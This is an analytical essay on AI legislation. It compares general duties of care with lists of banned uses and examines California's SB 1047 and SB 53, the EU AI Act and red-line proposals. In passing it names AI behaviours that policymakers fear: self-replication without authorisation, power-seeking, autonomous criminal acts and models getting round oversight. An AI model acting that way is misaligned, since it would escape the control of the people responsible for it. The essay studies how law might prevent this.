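# General Duties of Care and Lists of Banned Uses in AI Legislation

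## General duties, lists of bans, and the fear that the unlisted becomes allowed

Laws on artificial intelligence limit conduct in two main ways. Some impose a general duty, such as requiring developers to take reasonable care or to assess and reduce serious risks, and a regulator or court decides what that duty required in each case. Others list specific banned practices and define them in advance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans some kinds of "social scoring", the ranking of people by their behaviour or personal traits. One law can use both methods. A general duty can also come from outside the law that contains the bans, for instance from the law of negligence.

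Campaigners for bans usually call them red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, defines them as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Its examples include giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons and deploying systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the call, has also proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes that proposal but points out that it is still undecided what the limits are, how to measure them and who checks.

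One objection to such bans is that a list of forbidden uses may make every other use look acceptable. A company facing criticism can point out that its product is not on the list. Smuha and Yeung already read the AI Act's bans this way in *The European Union's AI Act*. The Act forbids emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, "thus permitting their use in other domains", as they put it, although they think such systems are deeply problematic everywhere. But their chapter also lists emotion recognition among the Act's "high-risk" systems, which must meet requirements on risk management and human oversight, so a shop that reads its customers' faces may still have to meet those requirements. The objection is stronger for systems that the Act treats as posing minimal risk and, in the words of *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), leaves "unregulated".

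Civil-society groups also worry that a ban with exceptions could loosen existing restraints. National data protection authorities had prohibited particular uses of face recognition before the AI Act. European Civic Forum's *Packed with loopholes* warns that governments may now use the Act to "legitimise" those uses through national legislation.

The usual reply is that bans are always proposed as part of a wider duty to manage risk, which covers whatever the list leaves out. Advocates describe their lists as partial. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading researchers, called their proposed lines a "non-exhaustive list" in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, acknowledges that red lines are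 "not a complete solution for all AI risks" and presents them as groundwork for shared standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. A World Economic Forum article (2025) adds that a useful red line should require developers to carry out system-wide monitoring and rigorous testing, not just filter outputs.

Much of this, though, is meant to keep AI systems from crossing the listed lines. Testing a model for self-replication helps a developer comply with a ban on self-replication, but gives it no duty to prevent harms that the list omits. The Global Call outlines a treaty with three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee implementation. None of these is a general duty of care. The Future Society, one of the campaign's two managing organisations, comes closest to addressing the problem. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable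 AI Risks* (2026) accepts that no one can anticipate every unacceptable outcome of general-purpose AI. It proposes that governments monitor incidents and draw new lines where the incidents show a need, which would close a gap only after an incident had exposed it.

The reply therefore depends on whether actual laws contain a residual duty, meaning a general duty that still applies to conduct no specific rule mentions. The places to look for one are California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and its successor SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; Articles 5 and 55 of the EU AI Act; statutes in Texas and Colorado; and the judge-made law of negligence.

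### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because a driver, a police officer and a judge can all apply it without deciding whether 50 is sensible. A duty to drive safely is a standard. It may allow 70 on a dry, empty road and require 30 in fog, and nobody knows for certain what it required on a given night until a court has ruled. Most countries apply both to the same road, so a driver who keeps to the limit in thick fog and hits a cyclist may still be guilty of careless driving. The offence of careless driving serves as the residual duty, and because of it few drivers believe the limit is a safe speed in all weather.

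The usual economic account of the choice between rules and standards comes from Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write, because somebody must study stopping distances and accident records before setting a speed limit, for example. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, costs more to follow, because each driver has to predict what a court would think or pay a lawyer to predict it. It also costs more to enforce, because a radar reading is not enough and the court must hear evidence about the weather, the traffic and the brakes.

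A lawmaker pays the cost of writing once and society pays the other two again and again, so the comparison turns on how often the conduct occurs. In simplified form, let F be the cost of drafting, a the cost to each person of learning what the law requires, and c the cost of deciding each case, with n people taking advice and m cases. A rule is cheaper overall when

F(rule) − F(standard) < n × [a(standard) − a(rule)] + m × [c(standard) − c(rule)]

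A hypothetical rule costs an extra $1 million to draft, and saves $100 per person advised and $5,000 per case. With 50,000 people and 200 cases, it saves $6 million and is worth writing. With ten people and one case, it saves only $6,000, and the lawmaker should have left the matter to a court.

Kaplow also argues that rules can lead to better behaviour. Because a rule is easier to learn than a standard, more people will learn it, and a somewhat crude rule that people know may produce better conduct than an ideal standard whose application they have to guess. (Experiments have since tested how people respond to precise and vague rules.) In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. A rule can be detailed, with different speed limits for rain, lorries and school hours, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Some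 of the bluntness that people blame on rules, such as a speed limit of 50 that bans harmless driving on a clear dawn and allows dangerous driving in fog, therefore comes from the law being simple rather than from its being a rule.

For AI, the analysis favours a rule for hiring software, because thousands of employers use it in broadly similar ways. It favours a standard for the most capable models, because only a handful of companies build them, each model differs from the last, and Fauchet expects any limit agreed today to need revision within a year or two. Two features of frontier AI complicate the case for a standard. Developers know far more than any regulator about what a precaution would cost them, and a vague duty gives them room to exaggerate that cost. A standard also gets its content from decisions about past conduct, which is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe that must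 not happen even once.

Some bans are precise rules, but others take as much judgement to apply as a duty of care. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* gives an example of the second kind: Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, urged a prohibition on AI systems that fail to comply with international human rights norms. The OECD essay contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where it is hard to tell an AI system that seeks power from one that gathers computing resources for a harmless task. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes a supreme ban on AI acts that cause gross harm or evade legitimate human control, but acknowledges that nobody can apply such words mechanically and that engineers need verifiable sub-rules. Regulators can also make a general duty more precise by adding codes and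 numerical thresholds.

### What each method does better

A duty of reasonable care lets a developer weigh the chance and size of a harm against the burden of a precaution, and go ahead when the comparison favours release. The best case for a ban is that some conduct should not be open to that defence. A maker of nerve gas, for example, cannot defend itself by showing that its safety management was excellent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as treating certain risks as intolerable, "requiring prohibition rather than managed mitigation".

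A ban also needs less trust in whoever applies it. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* favors bans because they make clear that the public decides whether and where AI is used. The OECD essay argues that developers should have to prove before deployment that their systems will not cross red lines, because fines and liability cannot deter an irreversible loss of human control.

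General duties work better than lists of bans when lawmakers cannot foresee what is coming. They also avoid a drafting problem that several interviewed researchers described. A legislature that wants to stop AI from dangerously accelerating its own development might ban models above some benchmark score, but the score is only a proxy for the danger. As one participant put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Vaguer wording, however, can be too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that "meaningful uplift", a phrase common in discussions of biological weapons, identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers that consistent enforcement would need. A duty of care lets authorities postpone the choice between precise and vague criteria until they have a particular model and its test results.

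Bans can also be mistaken. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the campaign's own organisers, recalls that OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and judges that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been an error. A duty of care would have allowed the required precautions to be relaxed as evidence came in. But the agenda also identifies the weak point of open-ended duties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define for themselves what level of risk is unacceptable, and the agenda expects that they "will set inadequate thresholds by default". If companies decide what a duty requires of them, it may restrain them less than a short, crude list of bans would.

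### Reading a list as closed

Critics of bans worry about an inference that courts call *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* translates as "the expression of one thing implies the exclusion of others". It is a canon, a presumption that judges use when they interpret statutes. Suppose a statute bans emotion recognition "in workplaces and schools" and a shop uses it on customers. A judge who applies the canon will treat the list as closed and hold that the ban doesn't cover the shop, because the legislature mentioned two settings and meant only those.

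Courts do not always apply the canon. California Globe's *Canon of Statutory Construction* explains that a list is more likely to count as a set of examples if it opens with "including" or "at a minimum", or ends with a general catch-all. If the statute read "in workplaces, schools and similar settings", the shop's lawyers would have to argue over whether a shop is a similar setting. Context can also defeat the canon, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Statutory Interpretation*. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog describes an appeals court that refused to use the canon in a dispute over visa records because it found the statute unambiguous. Judges also disagree about when the inference is sound. In a Supreme Court case on the appointment of acting officials, the majority and dissent were divided mainly over whether the canon applied, according to the Cato Institute's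 *SW General*.

A judge who accepts an argument from the canon decides only that this statute does not forbid the shop's conduct. The conduct may still be unlawful under privacy law, consumer law or negligence. The Congressional Research Service reports that American courts ordinarily assume Congress does not intend to change judge-made law, and that they disfavour readings that displace state law. A federal list of AI bans that did not mention negligence would therefore probably leave negligence law unchanged.

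### Three meanings of "permitted"

The fear that the unlisted becomes allowed mixes three different claims. The narrowest is that the statute does not punish unlisted conduct, which is true of any closed list and harmless if other law covers that conduct.

Nobody can establish from one statute that a practice is lawful under all law. A practice missing from the EU AI Act's list of bans may still break the EU's data protection regulation or its Digital Services Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines how the bans interact with both. But a statute can also displace other law. Where an EU law fully harmonises a field, member states may no longer add their own rules there. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed to this danger in the Commission's first proposal. The draft covered all AI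 systems but placed most of its obligations on high-risk ones, so it could have blocked national rules on systems it barely regulated, and leaving a practice off the list would then have had the effect of permitting it.

The remaining claim is that people come to regard unlisted conduct as acceptable. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, retells the well-known story of the retailer Target, whose analysis of shopping habits correctly predicted that a teenage customer was pregnant, which surprised her family. Target had broken no law, but it changed its approach because it had violated accepted norms. The story shows that people may find conduct unacceptable even when no law forbids it. It is weaker evidence about lists, because Target had no official list of banned predictions that it could cite to argue that its own was acceptable.

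Under a residual duty, unlisted conduct can still be illegal, which answers the claim that a list of bans makes everything else lawful. The duty's effect on attitudes is less certain, and presumably depends on whether engineers and managers know it exists and expect anyone to enforce it.

### Five questions for each law

Whether a law contains a residual duty, and how much that duty can do, comes out in the answers to five questions.

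1. Is the class of harms open or closed? A duty can be general in the care it demands and narrow in what it protects against. If a developer must take reasonable care only to prevent mass deaths or enormous property damage, then large-scale fraud against pensioners lies outside the duty just as surely as it would lie outside a list of bans.

2. Who sets the standard of conduct? It may be a court, a regulator or the developer itself. Participants in The Future Society's discussions suggested that regulators should chiefly measure whether companies keep to their own published safety policies. That makes promises enforceable, but whatever a company leaves out of its policy stays out of the law.

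3. Which models and stages are covered? A ban on a use takes hold when somebody deploys a system, and may not touch training or a company's internal use of a model. This matters because most existing bans are of that kind: *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that prohibitions there mostly concern how people use general-purpose AI, and seldom what it can do.

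4. Can the authority act before harm occurs? A duty that a court enforces only through damages leaves the developer to judge the risk first. Bans do not solve this by themselves, since an authority has to notice a breach before it can stop one, and in the same twenty jurisdictions only about half of the bans on uses name any means of detection.

5. Do other duties survive? Some statutes contain a savings clause, which leaves duties under other laws in place. Others displace state or national law, or create a safe harbour that protects from liability those who meet stated conditions. A statute with no general duty of its own may do little damage if it has a savings clause and negligence law stands behind it, while one that sweeps other law aside has to supply the residual duty itself.

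## SB 1047: the vetoed California duty of reasonable care

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed a general duty of care on developers of the largest AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The Assembly approved the bill on 28 August by 41 votes to 9, as Ghaffary (2024) reported, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), combined specific requirements, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, with broad duties of reasonable care and a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk.

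The bill applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, this term meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model could also create a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the limits on operations, but not the dollar amounts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill.

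### Three duties of care and a ban on release

Before training a covered model, a developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the model's risks. Under section 22603(a)(3)(A), the protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This wording treats the duty as something that already exists, though no earlier clause of the bill creates it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzed an early draft, pointed out that California law already made people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The clause is easiest to read as a reference to that older duty, applied to AI models.

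Section 22603(a)(8) contained the residual duty. After seven specific requirements, including cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, and publication of the safety protocol, it required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Suppose a developer met all seven requirements, but attackers could get round its safeguards by splitting a dangerous request among dozens of accounts. None of the seven mentioned linked accounts, but under (a)(8) that omission would not have excused the developer if a reasonable developer would have looked for such attacks.

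The clause came too early in the enrolled bill, which listed it among the steps required before training began, when nobody yet knew what the model would be able to do. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document from the bill's supporters, puts the same duty among the steps before release, where it would have been more useful.

Section 22603(b)(3) would have required a developer to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards against critical harm in place before releasing a model. The developer would also have had to test whether the model could cause such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. These duties would have applied to internal use as well, unless the developer was only training or evaluating the model or complying with the law. For example, a company would have had to meet them before using an unreleased model to write its commercial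 software.

Section 22603(c) then banned release, and the same kinds of internal use, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This is a prohibition in form, but it names no practice in advance, so a court would have had to decide case by case which risks were unreasonable. It also went further than the duties of care, because a developer might take every precaution that a sensible company would take and still end up with a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Subsection (c) would have forbidden the release of that model even though the developer had met its duty of care.

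### Three listed harms and a catch-all

Everything in these clauses depended on the meaning of "critical harm", and the definition began with three kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
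- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it.

Section 22602(g)(1)(D) added other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". If terrorists used a model to plan the bombing of several airliners, the attack would fit none of the three listed kinds of harm, since it would need no cyberattack and no unconventional weapon, but the catch-all could still have covered it. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to legislators in July to ask for several changes, including the removal of this "vague catch-all", but the legislature kept it.

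The definition therefore set a minimum size of harm but did not limit its kind. It would have covered a model that stole $600 million from pensioners on its own initiative, but not a $50 million fraud, however careless the developer had been. It also did not cover discrimination or intimate deepfakes. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill addressed hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that California legislates one problem at a time, and listed nine other bills on subjects such as deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions.

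The bill also excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled, and harms where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. These limits mattered most to developers who publish their models for anyone to modify. Lofgren feared that liability for other people's misuse would make these developers stop publishing. The California Chamber of Commerce argued, in comments that the Assembly committee reproduced, that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because no developer can foresee and block every use.

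Anthropic took the other side of that argument, using the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly do not blame the laptop's maker, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, and Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The argument is persuasive when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but weaker when anyone can download the model and train the refusals away. Even then, the developer can test for that possibility before publishing the model, and the bill required the safety protocol to address it.

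### Judging a developer by its rivals

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
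4. how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so none of them was a safe harbour. A developer that fully followed its own plan could still have lost in court if the plan was poor, so no company could have lowered its duty by promising less in its plan.

The comparison with rivals could have raised the standard of care or held it down. Four companies might test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If three hire biologists to attempt it under supervision and the fourth only runs a multiple-choice test, the fourth has an inferior protocol. If all four rely on the multiple-choice test, each can call its protocol comparable to the others. If one of them then brings in biologists, the other three look worse. This gives a careful company some power to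 raise the standard for everyone, but it also gives all four a reason to hope that none of them does so. Because the comparison was not conclusive, a court could still have found the whole industry careless, but it would have needed evidence of better practice from outside the industry. That evidence might have come from the bill's annual independent audits, starting in 2026, or from the guidance by government agencies and standards bodies that developers had to consider.

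### Putting numbers on reasonable care

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) and the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

The Hand formula shows what a developer has to weigh under a duty of reasonable care, although SB 1047 did not require courts to use it and juries rarely do such calculations. P is best defined as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm, since few precautions remove a danger entirely.

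Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on monitoring that makes it harder for criminals to attack a power grid with its model. A successful attack would do $500 million of damage, the minimum in the bill's definition. Reasonable care requires the monitoring if it lowers the probability of an attack by more than four percentage points, because the expected loss it prevents then exceeds its cost. A ten-point reduction prevents an expected loss of $50 million, but a one-point reduction prevents only $5 million, so the developer may do without the monitoring in that case.

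Suppose the danger is a pathogen that would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion. The precaution is a three-month delay for more testing and better safeguards, which costs the developer $50 million.

| Reduction in probability from the delay | Expected loss avoided | Does reasonable care require the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | Break-even |
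| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Yes, by a factor of 20 |

No accident records can show whether an event that has never happened has a probability of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Two honest experts can therefore differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions about whether the developer must wait. Much of the dispute between Lofgren and Wiener was about this probability. Lofgren cited research by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues to argue that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Wiener cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

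SB 1047 could not establish how likely a critical harm was, but it made trying to estimate that probability part of a developer's duty. Developers would have had to test for critical harms, record the results and assess, in an annual statement, the risk that their own protocol would prove insufficient. A developer that had never looked for a danger would have found it hard to defend a low estimate of its probability.

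### Penalties after harm, injunctions before it

Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill for breaches of these duties. Section 22606(a) allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for any later one. A court could impose these penalties only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or had created an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

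These sums were small beside the harms the bill was meant to prevent. In the pathogen example, a developer facing a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million penalty would count it as a cost of $10,000, and would be unlikely to spend $50 million to avoid it. The attorney general could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages, which would have been a far stronger deterrent. But a developer that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a $100 billion disaster has little financial reason to care about the rest of the loss.

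The power to act before harm therefore mattered more than the penalties. The bill let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, even without harm or imminent danger. But under existing California law, Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin, who wanted to reassure companies, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. A pathogen release would clearly meet that test, but a late annual statement probably would not.

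Section 22608, the bill's savings clause, would also have added the new duties to those under existing law and preserved existing rights and remedies. Someone injured by a model too small for the bill to cover, or in a way too minor to count as a critical harm, could still have sued for negligence. A developer could not have argued that the legislature had meant to permit whatever SB 1047 left out.

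### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The duty was stricter in earlier drafts. In the version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2024, developers had to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Those who could were exempt from most of the other safety requirements. By June the test for the exemption was "reasonable assurance", which the bill clarified only as not meaning full or practical certainty. The Chamber of Commerce called having to decide before training a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model that does not yet exist.

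The Assembly committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would need a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The draft had also required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee's staff worried that this wording required developers only to try their best, so the committee replaced it with a flat ban.

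On 15 August Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. A developer that had done everything possible but still could not vouch for its model would have failed the old standard but met the new one, because reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct rather than the result. The ban on release kept some of the older strictness, because it still depended on how dangerous the model was, but the final text narrowed it too. The June version applied to an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the enrolled version to a risk that it "will" cause or materially enable one.

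The same amendments added the four considerations for judging care to the bill. Anthropic had asked in July for the quality of a company's protocol to count, and an earlier draft had included a similar list for use in jury instructions. The amendments also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the perjury penalty for false certificates of compliance.

### The objection that the duty was too vague

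Opponents complained throughout that developers could not know what the bill required. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, called it "troublingly vague" in a letter of 2 August. The firm pointed out that the bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" said only that it did not mean certainty. Courts might eventually settle the meaning, the firm argued, but until then the uncertainty would discourage developers during the technology's most important years. The Chamber of Commerce described the requirements as "vague and impractical". According to ThePrint, OpenAI had argued that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill".

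The sponsors mainly replied that the standard was an old one. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, and maintains that the bill gave developers more clarity than that law does. The blogger thezvi added in *Guide to SB 1047* that the standard would not require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. In an interview with Lawfare (2024), Wiener said that developers could already be sued and that their existing liability was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill.

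Andreessen Horowitz disputed that last point. It argued that most users have a contract with the developer, and that California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, leaving those to the contract. This is a fair point about a business that loses money when its software fails, but it has little bearing on the victims of a pathogen or a power cut. Most of them would have no contract with the developer, and many would have suffered more than financial loss.

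The change to "reasonable care" addressed the complaint about an unfamiliar phrase, but it did less to clarify how much testing was enough. A court judging a surgeon can hear from other surgeons about how they perform the same operation. In 2024 there was no such settled practice for testing whether a model could help build a weapon, and Lofgren objected that the bill relied on standards and evaluations that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the leading companies had already promised such tests to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, had published draft guidance. He added that legislators would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards.

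Wiener's answer is strongest as an argument against detailed rules, because a legislature that required particular tests before anyone knew which ones work would probably choose badly. Anthropic accepted this point. Its own safety policy had taken months to write and still proved full of ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product. But Anthropic objected to officials enforcing such unsettled standards before any harm had occurred. It proposed that companies write their own protocols and answer for them in court if a catastrophe followed.

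That would have made the vagueness less of a burden for developers, since few would ever have had to argue about it, but it would also have given the public little protection against a first catastrophe. The August amendments went about halfway toward what Anthropic had asked for, and in a second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It was still uneasy that auditors would have to decide every year whether a company had taken reasonable care, and that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter of 19 August that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still found substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

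Some prominent researchers thought the bill modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it did not require developers to get a licence or a government agency's permission before training a model.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) did not cite the duty of care as a reason for the veto. His message to the Senate does not mention reasonable care, liability or vagueness. Its closest criticism is that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is an objection to what the standards covered.

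Newsom's main criticism was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". Lists of bans raise a similar worry, that people may assume whatever the law leaves out is safe. A residual duty does not remove that danger if it covers only some models. The residual duty in SB 1047's (a)(8) covered precautions that the drafters had not thought of, but only for models above the threshold. Models below it were subject only to the older law that the savings clause preserved, which few members of the public would have had in mind.

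Newsom also objected that the bill ignored context, such as whether a company deployed a system in a high-risk setting or used it for critical decisions. The duty of care did allow for context, since reasonable care requires less precaution when the risk is low. But every developer of a covered model had to provide the audits, annual statements and written protocol, however low the risk. Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

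Newsom still agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that severe consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the requirement to publish a safety plan but dropped the duty of reasonable care.

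## SB 53: California's duty to publish a safety plan and follow it

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but lets them decide how strict the plan is. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions care only in its opening findings, and none of its binding clauses requires developers to take reasonable care.

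### From the veto to a transparency law

After the veto, Newsom asked for recommendations from a group of researchers and policy experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the disclosures. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 based on the report and announced the change in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

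Industry groups still objected, and the legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. It also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Jason Winshell, a reporter at the San Francisco Public Press, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

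Earlier drafts would also have let the attorney general issue regulations changing which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that in the final version, the state's Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, so every change needs a new statute.

### "Due care" in the findings

In finding 1(p), the legislature says that it intends to create more transparency, but that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This closely resembles a duty of reasonable care, but it only describes what the legislature hopes developers will do. Courts may use findings to interpret an unclear clause, and section 5(b) requires them to read the Act liberally, but the Act has no operative clause on care for finding 1(p) to clarify.

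The penalty clause, section 22757.15, points the same way. It punishes a large developer for four failures:

- not publishing or sending a document that the Act requires;
- making a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
- not reporting a serious incident;
- not complying with its own safety plan.

A developer that avoids all four can be as careless as it likes without owing a penalty under SB 53.

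### Ten topics and no required answers

The main duty is in section 22757.12(a). It applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the Act's name for the safety plan. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

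1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess risks and mitigations;
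6. updating the framework;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The list is sensible, and a company that left out a topic would be breaking the law, but the company only has to describe how it approaches each one. For example, one developer might treat a model as dangerous if it can find a single unknown flaw in widely used software, while another might wait until a model can take over an entire corporate network unaided. Both would meet the requirement to describe their thresholds. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards"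 and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, argues that a company could satisfy the Act by publishing a framework admitting that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. That probably goes slightly too far, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that a page disclaiming any such protocols is not a framework. But a company could answer that objection by including one cheap test and a promise to consider the results.

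A company can also lower its own standard later. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act sets no test for whether the justification is good enough. It also does not specify which version binds the company between the change and its publication. This would help a company that wanted to drop a safeguard just before a launch.

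### Who pays when the strict developer slips

A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Unlike the penalties in SB 1047, this one does not require harm or imminent danger, and the state does not have to prove carelessness. It has to show only that the company did not do what it promised.

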